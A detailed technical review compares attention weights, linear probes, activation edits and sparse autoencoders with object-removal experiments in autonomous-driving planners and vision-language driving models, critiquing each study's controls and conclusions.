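Suppose a network has two layers and sees a pedestrian and a billboard. In the first layer, the billboard's vector takes 0.9 of its mixture from the pedestrian and 0.1 from itself, while the other vectors attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the output's vector takes 0.8 from the billboard and 0.2 from the pedestrian. Last and Sum both give the billboard 0.8 and the pedestrian 0.2. Rollout gives the pedestrian

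0.5 · 0.2 + (0.5 · 0.8) · (0.5 · 0.9) = 0.28

and the billboard 0.4 · (0.5 + 0.5 · 0.1) = 0.22. The pedestrian now comes first, because 0.18 of the 0.4 that the output took from the billboard's vector had originally come from her.

Rollout still doesn't account for what the vectors contain, so it would also assign importance to a billboard whose value vector is zero. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* adds that in a classifier, rollout does not depend on which class scores highest. Similarly, rollout in a planner can't distinguish an object that makes the car brake from one that makes it accelerate.

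To get one score per object, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez added the attention from the two planned positions that set the speed and from all 20 path points. This may put attention at a disadvantage, because 20 of the 22 terms concern steering and some objects affect only speed. R avoids this by taking the larger of the two effects. A closer match would compare attention from the two speed positions with the change in speed, and attention from the path points with the change in path.

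The last step determines how many objects to flag. The method ranks the objects by attention score and divides each score by the next one down. It cuts the list at the first ratio that exceeds a threshold β and flags every object before the cut. For example, four objects with scores of 0.30, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.09 give ratios of 1.2, 2.5 and 1.1. The method flags the first object with β = 1.15, the first two with β = 2.0, and none with β = 3.

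### Recall, precision and the vehicle ahead

No method was best on both recall and precision, and Last was worst on both at every threshold. Sum found more of the relevant objects, while Rollout raised fewer false alarms. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez explain that the multiplication in Rollout favours objects that get attention in many layers, whereas the addition in Sum also gives a high score to an object that a few heads attend to strongly. That strong attention can reflect a real influence or mean nothing.

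They broke down the results for Sum by type of road. The recall figures use β = 1.1 and the precision figures use β = 2.0, the thresholds at which Sum's overall recall and precision, respectively, were highest.

| Measure | Straight road, one lane | Straight road, several lanes | Intersection, one lane | Intersection, several lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one relevant object | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
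| Recall, two relevant objects | no such scenes | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Precision, one flagged object | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision, two flagged objects | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez attribute the 98.3% mainly to attention's tendency to flag the vehicle directly ahead. On a straight single-lane road, that is the only vehicle likely to matter. At intersections, the same tendency causes errors. In one example, attention flags a vehicle ahead that is already leaving the intersection and misses one that is crossing the car's path.

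The PlanT 2.0 paper suggests that the tendency comes from training. The planner learned to imitate PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert that sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula based on the distance and relative speed of the object ahead. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it. One test would be to train the same planner on an expert with a different rule for following traffic and see whether the planner's attention shifts.

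Kim and Canny's account of spurious attention blobs would also fit this mismatch between attention and object removal. The planner has to process the speed of the car ahead to determine whether to slow down, but if that car is travelling fast enough, deleting it doesn't change the plan.

The recall figures for two relevant objects are close to 50%, possibly because the methods often flagged only one object. A method that flags one object in such a scene can find at most half of the relevant ones. If Sum flagged one object every time and that object was relevant in 96% of scenes, its recall would be 48%. At β = 1.1, a gap of just over 10% between the top two scores is enough to cut the list after the first object. Attention may therefore have ranked both relevant objects at the top in many of these scenes, with the cut-off rule discarding the second. However, other mixtures of hits and misses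 would give the same average. Top-2 overlap doesn't depend on β, so it would show how often attention ranked both relevant objects at the top.

Low precision could also come from scenes in which no object is relevant. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez excluded those scenes when computing recall but not precision. If attention always flags the car ahead, and deleting that car changes the plan in 28% of scenes, precision will be 28% even if attention flags every relevant object. They give a similar explanation for the higher precision at intersections, where more of the vehicles are in potential conflict with the planner's own car.

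The drop-off rule adds to the problem because it uses only the ratios between objects. PlanT 2.0 can also attend to the map, the route and the speed limit. If all the objects together received only 1% of the attention, the rule could still flag the object with the most. A minimum attention score might remove many false alarms on quiet roads.

This also helps reconcile the results with the RFDS of 96.82. Sum found the relevant object in 85% to 98% of scenes that had only one, and finding that object is most of what the restricted expert needs. False alarms, the main weakness in the later study, do little harm to the expert's driving. The agreement is only rough, because the two planners differ and a vehicle's relevance to the expert is not the same as a large removal effect.

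### How the noise floors affect the result

A car whose removal raises the planned speed by 1.9 m/s, nearly 7 km/h, counts as irrelevant, so if attention flags it, the flag is a false alarm. For a fixed set of flagged objects, lowering the floors cannot reduce precision, because it can only turn false alarms into correct flags. Recall could rise or fall. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez report results for only one pair of floors, so it is unclear how many false alarms lie just below them.

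The floors guard against counting an object as relevant merely because deleting it shifted the rest of the list. But applying the same floors everywhere is probably too strict in quiet scenes. A list with one object has only one possible order, so it has no ordering noise. On single-lane straight roads, no scene in the data set had more than one relevant object, which suggests that noise there rarely came near the floors.

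An experimenter could use lower floors by computing each plan for 16 random orders of the list, with and without the object, and comparing the averages. If the noise is independent from one order to the next, averaging would reduce it to about a quarter.

Some false alarms may also be relevant vehicles that the removal test misses because another vehicle would have stopped the car anyway. Lusvarghi and colleagues describe this weakness in their paper on relevance modelling.

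### A tenfold gap in separation

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez also measured how clearly each score separates relevant objects from the rest. For removal, they divided the R of each relevant object by the average R of the irrelevant objects in the same scene. For attention, they divided the score of each flagged object by the average score of the unflagged ones. They used only scenes in which all three attention methods had found every relevant object. At the 95th percentile, the ratio for removal was about ten times the ratios for attention.

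Most of this gap could come from the two measures' different scales. R can be almost zero for a distant parked car, and dividing by such a small number gives a huge ratio, whereas softmax attention never reaches zero. As an invented example, if the other objects average 0.05 on both measures, a relevant object with R = 3 and an attention score of 0.30 has ratios of 60 and 6 respectively. Squaring all the attention scores would widen their ratio without changing how the objects rank.

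The gap still matters in practice. When attention scores are close together, a small change in the threshold changes which objects are flagged, and an engineer can't tell how much influence an object has from its score. But the tenfold figure doesn't show whether attention ranks the objects correctly, and it describes only the upper end of the distribution.

### Gradient-weighted attention

All three scores use attention weights from a single run of the network. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez left out methods that need further computation, such as a backward pass for gradients, because they wanted scores that a car could compute while driving. *GMAR* (2025), for example, is a gradient-based version of rollout developed for image transformers.

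Multiplying attention weights by gradients could correct a known fault of attention, giving a high weight to an object that has no effect. In the invented model from the start, attention gives the billboard a weight of 0.8 and the pedestrian 0.2, but the billboard's value is zero. The speed is 8 · max(0, 1 − m), where m is the attention mixture. Changing the billboard's weight alone doesn't change m, so the derivative is zero and the billboard's score, weight times derivative, is also zero. For a faint pedestrian with p = 0.1, the same calculation gives 0.2 · (−8) · (10 · 0.1) = −1.6 m/s, exactly her effect on the speed. With the pedestrian in plain view, her score is zero because the speed has saturated at zero.

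Gradients would also let an experimenter examine speed and steering separately. The PlanT 2.0 results are therefore evidence against three ways of combining raw attention weights, but they do not show how well attention combined with gradients would perform.

The planner's design may also affect whether attention weights agree with intervention results. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the most attended 5% of cells in VLG-Drive, the path moved much further than when they replaced random cells. VLG-Drive's three decoder layers all read from the same stored cells, so an attention weight refers directly to a cell's features. In PlanT 2.0, the objects' vectors exchange information over eight layers, so a weight is harder to trace to a single object.

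Offline analysis of PlanT has little need for attention weights as a proxy for object removal, because removal itself is fast. The original planner took 10.79 milliseconds per run on a desktop graphics card. Deleting each of 20 objects in turn and rerunning the planner would take roughly a fifth of a second, or less if the card processed several object lists at once.

### Shortcuts that neither attention nor deletion would reveal

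Gerstenecker and colleagues had already edited PlanT 2.0's input a year earlier, mostly by moving things. They were looking for the causes of its driving errors and did not compare the results with attention. In several scenes the planner turned out to rely on shortcuts:

- When they moved a construction site to the opposite lane or to the right of the car's lane, the planner still swerved as if the site were blocking its way.
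- When they removed the cones and left the main warning sign, the planner didn't react to the obstacle.
- When they turned the car by about 10 to 15 degrees while it was waiting to overtake, the planned speed jumped to normal driving despite oncoming traffic. This happened in all four scenes they tested.
- When they moved the car closer to a parked vehicle that was about to pull out, the planner slowed down as expected. But at distances below 6 metres it planned to drive at 36 km/h.
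- When they raised the speed limit, the planned stopping point moved closer to a crossing pedestrian.

Deleting objects would reveal some of this, because it would show that the cones matter and the sign does not. Deleting the whole construction site would change the path a lot, and an attention map that highlighted the cones would be consistent with that. Both results would be correct, but an engineer might conclude from them that the planner understands obstacles. Moving the site shows that the planner responds to its presence but largely ignores which lane it is in.

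The rotation shortcut is harder to find because it isn't tied to any object. Gerstenecker and colleagues trace it to PDM-Lite, which starts to turn out only when the road is clear. In the training data, a car at an angle therefore already had a gap to enter, and the planner learned to treat its own angle as a sign that it could go. PlanT 2.0's input list has no entry for this angle. Turning the car changes the relative position and heading of everything else in the input, so no single attention weight can represent the angle.

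The same experiment would be a useful test of attention. If the planner stops responding to oncoming traffic once the car has turned far enough, deleting an oncoming vehicle should change the planned speed at 0 degrees and have little effect at 30 degrees. If attention is faithful, that vehicle's score should also be lower at 30 degrees than at 0. No such comparison exists for PlanT 2.0.

These edits cover only a few selected scenes, so they don't show how common the errors are. Gerstenecker and colleagues caution that some of the errors may be specific to CARLA's scenarios or to the expert. The planner otherwise drives well by the simulator's standards, with a driving score of 92.4 on the Bench2Drive benchmark, compared with 97.02 for the expert.

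### Training attention to look sensible

If a model's attention highlights the wrong places, a developer can train it to highlight the right ones. Porres, Xiao and colleagues did this in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (2024) with CIL++, a transformer that drives from three camera images. They report that the original model's attention maps were far from readable even when it drove perfectly.

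They used CARLA's own data to mark the vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders within a set distance. During training they added a penalty for attention that departed from these masks. Leaving out a small constant for numerical stability, the penalty is

L = Σⱼ Mⱼ · log(Mⱼ/Aⱼ)

where Mⱼ is image cell j's share of the marked area and Aⱼ is the average attention that the cell receives in the last layer. The penalty is zero when the two distributions match, and grows when marked cells get too little attention. The masks are needed only in training.

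Driving improved, especially when data were scarce. With 14 hours of training data from one town, the share of routes completed in another town rose from 41% to 79%. With 55 hours from six towns, the share rose only from 70% to 73%, but infractions fell and the driving score rose from 36 to 58. The attention maps also became much easier to read, with clear outlines of the marked objects.

Porres and colleagues did not test whether the highlighted objects caused the model's driving decisions, for example by removing a highlighted vehicle and checking whether the steering or acceleration changed. They leave causal questions to future work. They support the maps with a few examples. In one, the original and retrained models both brake for a pedestrian, but only the retrained model's map makes sense to a viewer.

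A map that was trained to match a mask is weak evidence about the model, because the match shows mainly that the training worked. CIL++ can also use information that the map doesn't show. After the last layer, it averages the vectors of all image cells and computes the steering and acceleration from the average, so a patch of sky that no other cell attends to still contributes its own vector. The penalty applied only to the last of four layers, so earlier layers could have mixed information from the background into the cells that the map highlights.

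The better driving shows that the penalty changed what the network learned. It may have made the network rely more on vehicles and lane markings. Learning to locate these objects could also have improved its features generally, as training on an additional task often does. Comparing how the two versions of CIL++ respond when a building and then a car are erased from the same images would help distinguish these explanations.

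One alternative that Porres and colleagues tried limits the driving network more directly, by multiplying the camera image by a predicted mask before passing it to the network. Pixels that the mask sets to zero can then affect the driving only by changing the mask. This version completed 66% of the routes in the 14-hour experiment, fewer than the version with the attention penalty.

Developers still use attention as evidence that such training has worked. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (2026) describes a driving model pretrained to learn about important traffic objects. During planning, the model paid much more attention to these objects than a baseline model did, and the paper takes this as verification that the pretraining succeeded. The measurement shows that attention shifted to the objects. To find out whether the planned path also depends on them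 more, the developers would have to remove the objects from the scene for both models and compare how much each path changes.

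## Linear probes against vehicle removal and edited activations

Linear probes, like attention weights, can be compared with interventions on the same driving model. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three driving models. The probes could partly decode where other vehicles were about to go. But driving got worse when the researchers removed the other vehicles from the scene. They also edited the activations that represent a single vehicle, but they measured the effect with a second probe and didn't let the edited model drive.

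### Decoding where other vehicles will be

Two of the models were trained for the study, one by behaviour cloning (imitating recorded human driving) and the other by reinforcement learning (trial and error in a simulator). The third, SMART, is an existing design that predicts the paths of many vehicles at once. All three learned from Waymo's nine-second traffic recordings. Like PlanT, they receive lists instead of camera images. The lists for the first two contain the car's own state, up to 127 other vehicles and the 200 nearest points of the road map.

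The probe predicts where another vehicle will be one, two, three or four seconds later. Jeon and colleagues lay an 8 × 8 grid over the car's surroundings, and the probe picks one cell. In their collision analysis, the grid is 100 metres wide, so each cell is 12.5 metres square, wide enough for three lanes.

Each cell gets an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The probe's overall score is macro F1, the plain average over all 64 cells, so a cell that vehicles rarely reach counts as much as a busy one. A probe that was perfect on six cells and always wrong on the other 58 would score 6/64, or about 0.094.

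Some of these positions are easy to predict without a driving model, since a parked car stays where it is. As a baseline, the researchers trained the same kind of probe directly on the raw input and subtracted its score:

gain = F1(probe on activations) − F1(probe on raw input)

| Training scenes | Behaviour cloning, 1 s ahead | Behaviour cloning, 4 s ahead | Reinforcement learning, 1 s ahead | Reinforcement learning, 4 s ahead |
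|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.057 |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.068 |
| 10,000 | 0.070 | 0.019 | 0.056 | −0.008 |
| 80,000 | 0.061 | 0.016 | not trained | not trained |

For behaviour cloning, the one-second gain rises with the number of training scenes up to about 10,000, then levels off. Driving performance follows a similar curve. On unseen scenes, the car covered an average of 56% of the distance to the goal after training on 100 scenes, and 81% after training on either 10,000 or 80,000.

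The reinforcement-learning model breaks this pattern, showing that driving can improve without a rise in probe score. Between 1,000 and 10,000 training scenes, its rate of collisions with other vehicles fell from 6.0% to 2.3%, while the four-second gain fell from 0.068 to just below zero. When it drove best, a linear probe predicted the more distant future no better from its activations than from the raw input. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the model increasingly favours the near future. The baseline may also have risen, because they find that trajectories in the reinforcement-learning simulations are easier to predict from raw input.

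The baseline itself is weak. Behaviour-cloning probes never reach an F1 of 0.10, so with a gain of 0.070 the raw-input probe must score below 0.03. A simple rule would probably do much better, namely to assume that every vehicle keeps its current velocity. If a vehicle is at position p with velocity v, the rule puts it at p + tv after t seconds, and the nearest cell centre c is the one with the largest value of

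c · (p + tv) − |c|²/2

The constant-velocity rule is linear in p and v, so a linear classifier that receives both could apply it. The raw-input probe evidently did not, perhaps because the input describes motion in a less convenient form. The gain therefore shows that the network has made positions easier to read out. Testing whether the network forecasts traffic better than the rule would require a direct comparison.

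With more training data, the probe's gain on the behaviour-cloning model became concentrated on vehicles that would be close to the car a second later, but it did not differ between approaching and receding vehicles. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the model learns to filter out irrelevant vehicles. Before collisions, the probe's signal near the car rose clearly only in the last second, and they infer that the model detects the dangerous vehicle too late to avoid it.

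Both conclusions are about what the model uses, which a probe can't establish. A distant vehicle that is hard to decode might still change the plan. The model might also represent a dangerous vehicle early without using that information in the plan. Removing the vehicle and measuring the plan again would distinguish some of these cases.

### Driving without the other vehicles

Jeon and colleagues removed vehicles at random, deleting a fraction of the moving traffic in each of 10,000 unseen scenes, and let the model drive in the simulator. When they removed all of the moving traffic, the car left the road more often and made less progress towards its goal, although driving should be easier with nobody to give way to or collide with. The decline was smaller for models trained on more data.

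The researchers think the models rely partly on a spurious cue, the presence of other vehicles. For instance, a car in the next lane shows roughly where the road goes, and a model that had learned to use this cue would lose it in an empty scene.

Another possible explanation is that the models fail because empty roads are rare in their training data. Waymo's recordings nearly always contain other traffic, and Jeon and colleagues name this bias as the likely cause of the problem. If so, the models may use other vehicles properly in normal traffic and fail only when the vehicle list is empty. Attention can contribute to such a failure because, when the vehicles are removed, the remaining inputs receive a larger share of it than they ever did in training.

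The two readings make different predictions for ordinary scenes. If the car steers by its neighbours, removing a few of them should disturb the steering. If the empty list is the problem, performance should hold up until almost all of them are gone. Another test would put one parked vehicle back, far from the car's route. That vehicle gives no useful information about where to drive, so if it restored normal driving, the empty list would be the cause. The paper emphasises the drop in performance when the car drives alone, which both readings can explain.

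To study the failures, the researchers took the 100 scenes with the largest gap in performance and used a probe to decode the car's own plan. In their example, the solitary car crashes after about four seconds, and the decoded plan then stops pointing to the goal. With traffic present, the car also crashes, about two seconds later, but the decoded plan recovers. The researchers suspect that the plan's collapse causes the poor driving. But the plan in the example collapses after the crash, so the poor driving could equally well have caused the collapse.

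These results don't allow a vehicle-by-vehicle comparison like the one Lusvarghi and Gozalvez made for PlanT 2.0, because the probe gives a result for each vehicle but the removal experiment gives only one for a whole group. Deleting vehicles one at a time would show whether the vehicles with the largest probe gain are also the ones whose removal changes the plan.

### Editing one vehicle's activations

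A different intervention leaves the scene alone and changes what the network represents about it. It works as follows:

1. Choose a vehicle o and take its activations gₒ, a vector of 128 numbers, at an early layer.
2. Choose a target cell l where the network should "expect" the vehicle to be.
3. Look up the weights wₗ that the probe uses to recognise this cell, one vector for each time horizon, and average them.
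4. Add the average to the vehicle's activations, scaled by a strength α:

   g′ₒ = gₒ + α · (1/|S|) · Σₛ wₗˢ

   where S is the set of time horizons.
5. Run the remaining layers, and decode the car's own future cell with a second probe at a later layer.

Jeon and colleagues edited activations in two kinds of cases. In "adaptiveness" cases, they mostly moved the other vehicle's predicted position into or out of the car's path to see if the car's plan would adapt. In "recovery" cases, they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one. They counted an edit as a success when the decoded plan changed as intended.

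| Intended change | Behaviour cloning | Reinforcement learning | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different route | 20 of 23 | 12 of 21 | 13 of 23 |
| Higher speed | 4 of 15 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 18 |
| Lower speed | 4 of 5 | 9 of 16 | 8 of 9 |
| Recovery | 8 of 16 | 5 of 5 | 7 of 13 |
| Reported total | 36 of 59 | 37 of 58 | 40 of 64 |

The SMART rows add up to 41 of 63 because the paper's breakdown by type of change differs from its totals by one case. Each model's success rate is between 61% and 64%.

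This is better evidence than decoding alone. If the later layers never used the vehicle's activations, the edit could not have changed the car's decoded plan. The paper concludes that predictions about surrounding vehicles causally affect the planning. But the outcome is still a probe's guess about where the car will be, based on activations that the model may or may not turn into steering and speed. The behaviour-cloning model computes its action from those later activations, so the researchers could have recorded how the action changed in the same run. They could also have applied the edit at every time step and let the car drive. The paper's claim of fewer collisions "in the internal representations" is accurate, but the result doesn't extend to the car's actual driving.

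If the car's own probe uses the 100-metre grid, the car sits at the corner where the four central cells meet, and the line between two columns runs straight ahead of it. A shift of a few centimetres across this line changes the decoded cell. Along the road, the grid is very coarse. One second ahead, average speeds of 1 m/s and 12 m/s both lead to the same row, and even four seconds ahead a row covers a range of about 3 m/s. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that discrete cells can blur detailed behaviour. The coarse grid might hide some of the speed increases that seem to be missing in the behaviour-cloning model, though the other two models often passed the same test.

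The most serious gap is that the paper reports no control rate. A large enough push in any direction will disturb the later layers, so the successes need to be compared with those from random directions of the same length. The appendix shows five example scenes in which the researchers assigned the other vehicle a random cell. The car's plan stayed the same in some, ended at the wrong destination in one, and zigzagged in another. These examples suggest that the correct cell often has a more sensible effect than a random one, but the paper gives no counts. Random cells are also a different control from random directions, because each one still uses weights that the probe has learned.

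Such a control would also need more cases. If random directions had produced the intended change in 29 of the 59 behaviour-cloning cases, the difference from 36 could easily be due to chance.

### Two controls from language research

Probing for hidden information about vehicles is new, but researchers who study language models have long worked on the same two problems. A probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself, and the information it finds may not affect the model's behaviour.

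Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks to measure how much a probe learns on its own. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks on the real labels but less accurate on the random ones, which is one reason to keep probes simple.

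In driving, the natural counterpart of a word is the cell a vehicle currently occupies. Many vehicles will still be in or near that cell a second later, so a probe can score well by reading the present position alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar confound in language models, where a step's position in a chain of reasoning partly predicts the label. One of its controls gives every position a fixed random label. Another shuffles the real labels among examples at the same position, so a probe that scores higher than this control must be using information beyond position.

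On the driving grid, this second kind of control would shuffle the future cells among vehicles that start in the same cell. Jeon and colleagues instead compare their probes with raw input. That baseline shows what the network adds to its input, but it doesn't distinguish a forecast from a clearer record of the vehicle's current position.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a representation cannot help with a random task. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, although other tests had suggested that it was the least able to learn a task by itself. Activations that clearly identify a word make that word's random label easy to look up. A driving network that stored every vehicle's current cell precisely would likewise help a probe with the control task, and the probe's selectivity would look poor.

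Even a perfectly controlled probe can find information that the model never uses, such as the billboard's colour in the invented model. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by removing the property from the representation and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. In the simplest case a probe reads the property along one direction w, and the experimenter subtracts the part of the activations x that lies along it:

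x′ = x − (wᵀx / wᵀw) · w

In experiments on the language model BERT, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could decode a property and how important that property was for the model's task.

The edit by Jeon and colleagues added a direction, which shows that later layers can respond to it. This kind of erasure would test whether the model also needs the direction for ordinary driving. A researcher could erase the directions for future positions from every vehicle's activations and then let the car drive. If this increased collisions and erasing random directions did not, the result would show that the model depends on what the probe decodes.

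An unchanged result would be harder to interpret, because the same information may remain in other directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that ablating a single direction does not test necessity. The remedy, as its main title suggests, is to train a new probe after the erasure and check whether it can still detect the property.

### Right in the activations, wrong in the answer

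A vision-language model answers questions about a scene, so a probe's accuracy can be compared directly with the model's. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for six models small enough to run in a car. They used the CARLA simulator to render sets of images that differ in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian is present or which of a truck's blinkers is on. They trained linear probes to tell the versions apart and tested them in a town that was not in the training data.

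They also steered the models by adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model described the image. A case counted as a success if at least one of several strengths changed the description as intended, for example from the left blinker to the right, and the rest stayed accurate. The results for the blinker at a distance of five metres were:

| Model | Correct answers | Probe accuracy, last layer | Successful steering |
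|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 100% | 100% | 36 of 47 |
| Qwen3-VL | 100% | 99.9% | 32 of 33 |
| VST-RL | 81% | 99.7% | 42 of 42 |
| VST-SFT | 58% | 98.1% | 37 of 38 |
| InternVL3.5 | 50% | 99.9% | 26 of 31 |
| DriveFusionQA | 50% | 89.2% | 15 of 17 |

InternVL3.5 and DriveFusionQA, a model adapted to driving, answered questions about blinkers no better than chance, although a probe could identify the correct blinker from their activations. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure, as opposed to a perceptual failure, in which the probe can't find the information either. Perceptual failures were more common with distant objects. Probes on the last layer were only 60% to 67% accurate at identifying a pedestrian's walking direction, even at five metres, and the models' answers were again close to chance.

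The comparison is unusually clean because the probe and the model read the same vector in the same way. The last layer's activations h go through a linear step that gives every word a score. Between the two answers, the model prefers "left" if

(u_left − u_right)ᵀ h > 0

where u_left and u_right are the weights for the two words. The probe computes wᵀh + b from the same h. The information is there for a linear readout, and the model's own readout misses it.

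But a wrong answer doesn't prove that the information has no effect. A model that gives the same answer every time would score exactly 50% on a balanced test. The blinker might still shift the probability of "left" from 90% to 70% without changing the answer. Measuring the probabilities would show such a shift.

InternVL3.5 failed to name the correct blinker, but pushing its activations along the probe's direction changed the description in 26 of 31 cases. Ovis2.5 always answered correctly and was the hardest to steer. Steering therefore shows that a hard enough push along a direction can influence the output, but not that the model relies on that direction without steering. The same limit applies to the edited vehicle activations.

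DriveFusionQA showed the opposite pattern. The probes found the pedestrian count well encoded, but steering changed the number of pedestrians in the model's description in only 3 of 38 cases. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that training the model for driving may have weakened the influence of this information, though they note that they didn't search for the best way to steer. Their other results count against this suggestion. When asked how many pedestrians were ahead, the model was right 83.4% of the time, so it must have used some information about the count. It may not have used that information for the general description that the steering test required.

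To check the probes, the researchers applied those trained on simulated images to real photographs from the nuScenes driving data set. The probes detected pedestrians with 82% to 98% accuracy, so they are unlikely to have learned a quirk of the simulator. The study has no driving output, so it doesn't show whether a model that misreports a blinker would also drive wrongly.

### Features inside two planners

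Probes find only the quantities that a researcher thinks to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. It is a small network that rewrites a vector of activations x as a combination of a few features:

x ≈ Dz

The columns of D are the feature directions, and z gives how active each one is, with most entries zero. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, trained such autoencoders on the activations just before scoring in GTRS and iPad, two planners that score many candidate paths and choose the best. To name a feature, they looked at the scenes in which it was most active, and they found several features that respond to a car ahead.

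They then distinguished between a feature's activation and its attribution, an estimate of how much it contributes to the score of the chosen path. The two rankings differ considerably in the scene they present. For example, a feature for yellow markings at left turns was highly active but counted against the chosen path, which went straight. Attribution is closely related to a gradient, so for a sparser selection of features they also intervened. They replaced a feature's activation with its average over the data set and measured how much each score changed, which is a removal effect inside the network.

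By this analysis, the features for a car ahead influence every score that GTRS computes, including the one for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the data, since a car close ahead often means a junction or a red light. That would be a shortcut like the one Gerstenecker and colleagues found in PlanT 2.0. However, the name "car ahead" comes from inspecting images, which may have other things in common, such as brake lights or a junction. Erasing the car from the image while keeping the traffic light would test both whether the name is accurate and whether the model uses the shortcut.

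Removing the rear camera's image from iPad's input left the features unchanged, and the gradient from the prediction to this camera was too small to measure. The two results agree in this case, and neither depends on interpreting the features.

Motzkus and Bernhard ran the most direct test of whether the planner GTRS uses particular features. They set three features to zero and had the planner choose its paths again. The NAVSIM benchmark, rather than the planner itself, scored the chosen paths, so the outcome is much closer to driving than a decoded grid cell is.

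| Score | Autoencoder inserted | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The planner became more cautious, and its overall score rose above the 0.524 of the original GTRS, which has no autoencoder. The researchers picked the three features for their influence on the scores and don't say what the features represent, so the result shows that the planner uses them but not what it uses them for.

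It also lacks a noise floor. An autoencoder reproduces the activations imperfectly, so inserting one changes the score even before any feature is switched off. Across four versions of the autoencoder that each preserved at least 98% of the variance in the activations, the overall score ranged from 0.418 to 0.552. Small inaccuracies at this layer can therefore move the score by about as much as switching off the three features did, though the largest of these changes was a loss. Switching off many random sets of three similarly active features would show how unusual a gain of 0.096 is.

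## Object removal and internal traces in Alpamayo 1

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) tried to trace the effect of removing a single object from the camera image through to the planned path, which none of the probing studies above did. They erased single cars, pedestrians and traffic lights from photographs, measured how far the path planned by Alpamayo 1, a driving model from NVIDIA, moved, and compared the network's activations before and after.

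### One object, one still image

Alpamayo 1, first released as Alpamayo-R1, is a vision-language-action model, which writes text and plans a path. A vision encoder turns each camera image into a set of vectors called tokens. A language model with 36 layers reads these tokens together with the car's recent motion and writes a short reason for the next manoeuvre. A third network, the trajectory expert, then plans the path. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the model, the expert starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps. The resulting path has 64 waypoints covering 6.4 seconds, and a different random seed gives a different path.

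Panda and colleagues built a benchmark, Counter-nuScenes, from 210 scenes in the nuScenes driving data set. For each scene, they took the front-camera frame with the most objects, outlined every object automatically, and had Google's Gemini replace one object at a time with plausible background. This gave 3,062 edited images, an average of 14.6 per scene.

The model produces K random paths for each image. Writing p̄ₜ for their mean position at waypoint t, the two measures for a removed object o are

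AD(o) = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖p̄ₜ(without o) − p̄ₜ(original)‖

FD(o) = ‖p̄_T(without o) − p̄_T(original)‖

where T is the number of waypoints. The average deviation (AD) covers the whole path, and the final deviation (FD) covers only its end. Neither compares the path with what the human driver did. Both use the mean path, so they can miss a change in the range of options. If half the original paths stop and half continue for 20 metres, and after the removal all of them stop at 10 metres, FD is zero.

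Panda and colleagues gave the model a single still image and set the input from all other cameras to zero. In the model card, *Alpamayo 1* (2025), NVIDIA specifies four cameras with four frames each and warns that the model is "only tested under this setting". A still image can't show whether a pedestrian is walking or the car ahead is braking.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, found that blanking the camera input was enough to move Alpamayo 1's path by 3.24 m on average. *VLADriveBench* (2026), which tested Alpamayo models in a simulator, says that unfamiliar images probably weaken the models' vision and give the written reasoning more influence. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave the successor model, Alpamayo 1.5, all 16 images from nuScenes, so the data set did not force the restriction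 on input images.

### Large vehicles and red lights

| Class | Objects | Mean AD (m) | Middle half of AD values (m) | Mean FD (m) | Ranked first in its scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 | 0.085–0.763 | 1.889 | 19.1% |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.540 | 0.117–1.003 | 1.454 | never |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 | 0.089–0.703 | 1.419 | 16.4% |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 | 0.071–0.624 | 1.399 | 7.7% |
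| Person | 604 | 0.458 | 0.059–0.643 | 1.318 | 7.9% |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.399 | 0.059–0.565 | 1.022 | 3.6% |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 | 0.054–0.393 | 0.984 | 5.0% |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.284 | 0.029–0.316 | 0.759 | never |

A randomly chosen object would rank first in its scene 6.9% of the time, because there are 210 first places for 3,062 objects. Buses and trucks ranked first far more often. People and traffic lights ranked first at close to the chance rate, which is notable for traffic lights, given their small size, if larger objects generally rank higher.

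An object's area in the image correlated weakly with its AD, at 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variance. The pattern was clearer within scenes, where first-ranked objects covered 38,706 pixels on average, second-ranked ones 13,932, and those below fifth place fewer than 5,000. Larger objects may have a higher AD because they are often close to the car and relevant to its path, or because removing them means repainting more of the image. Repainting an equally large patch of empty road or building would separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such control.

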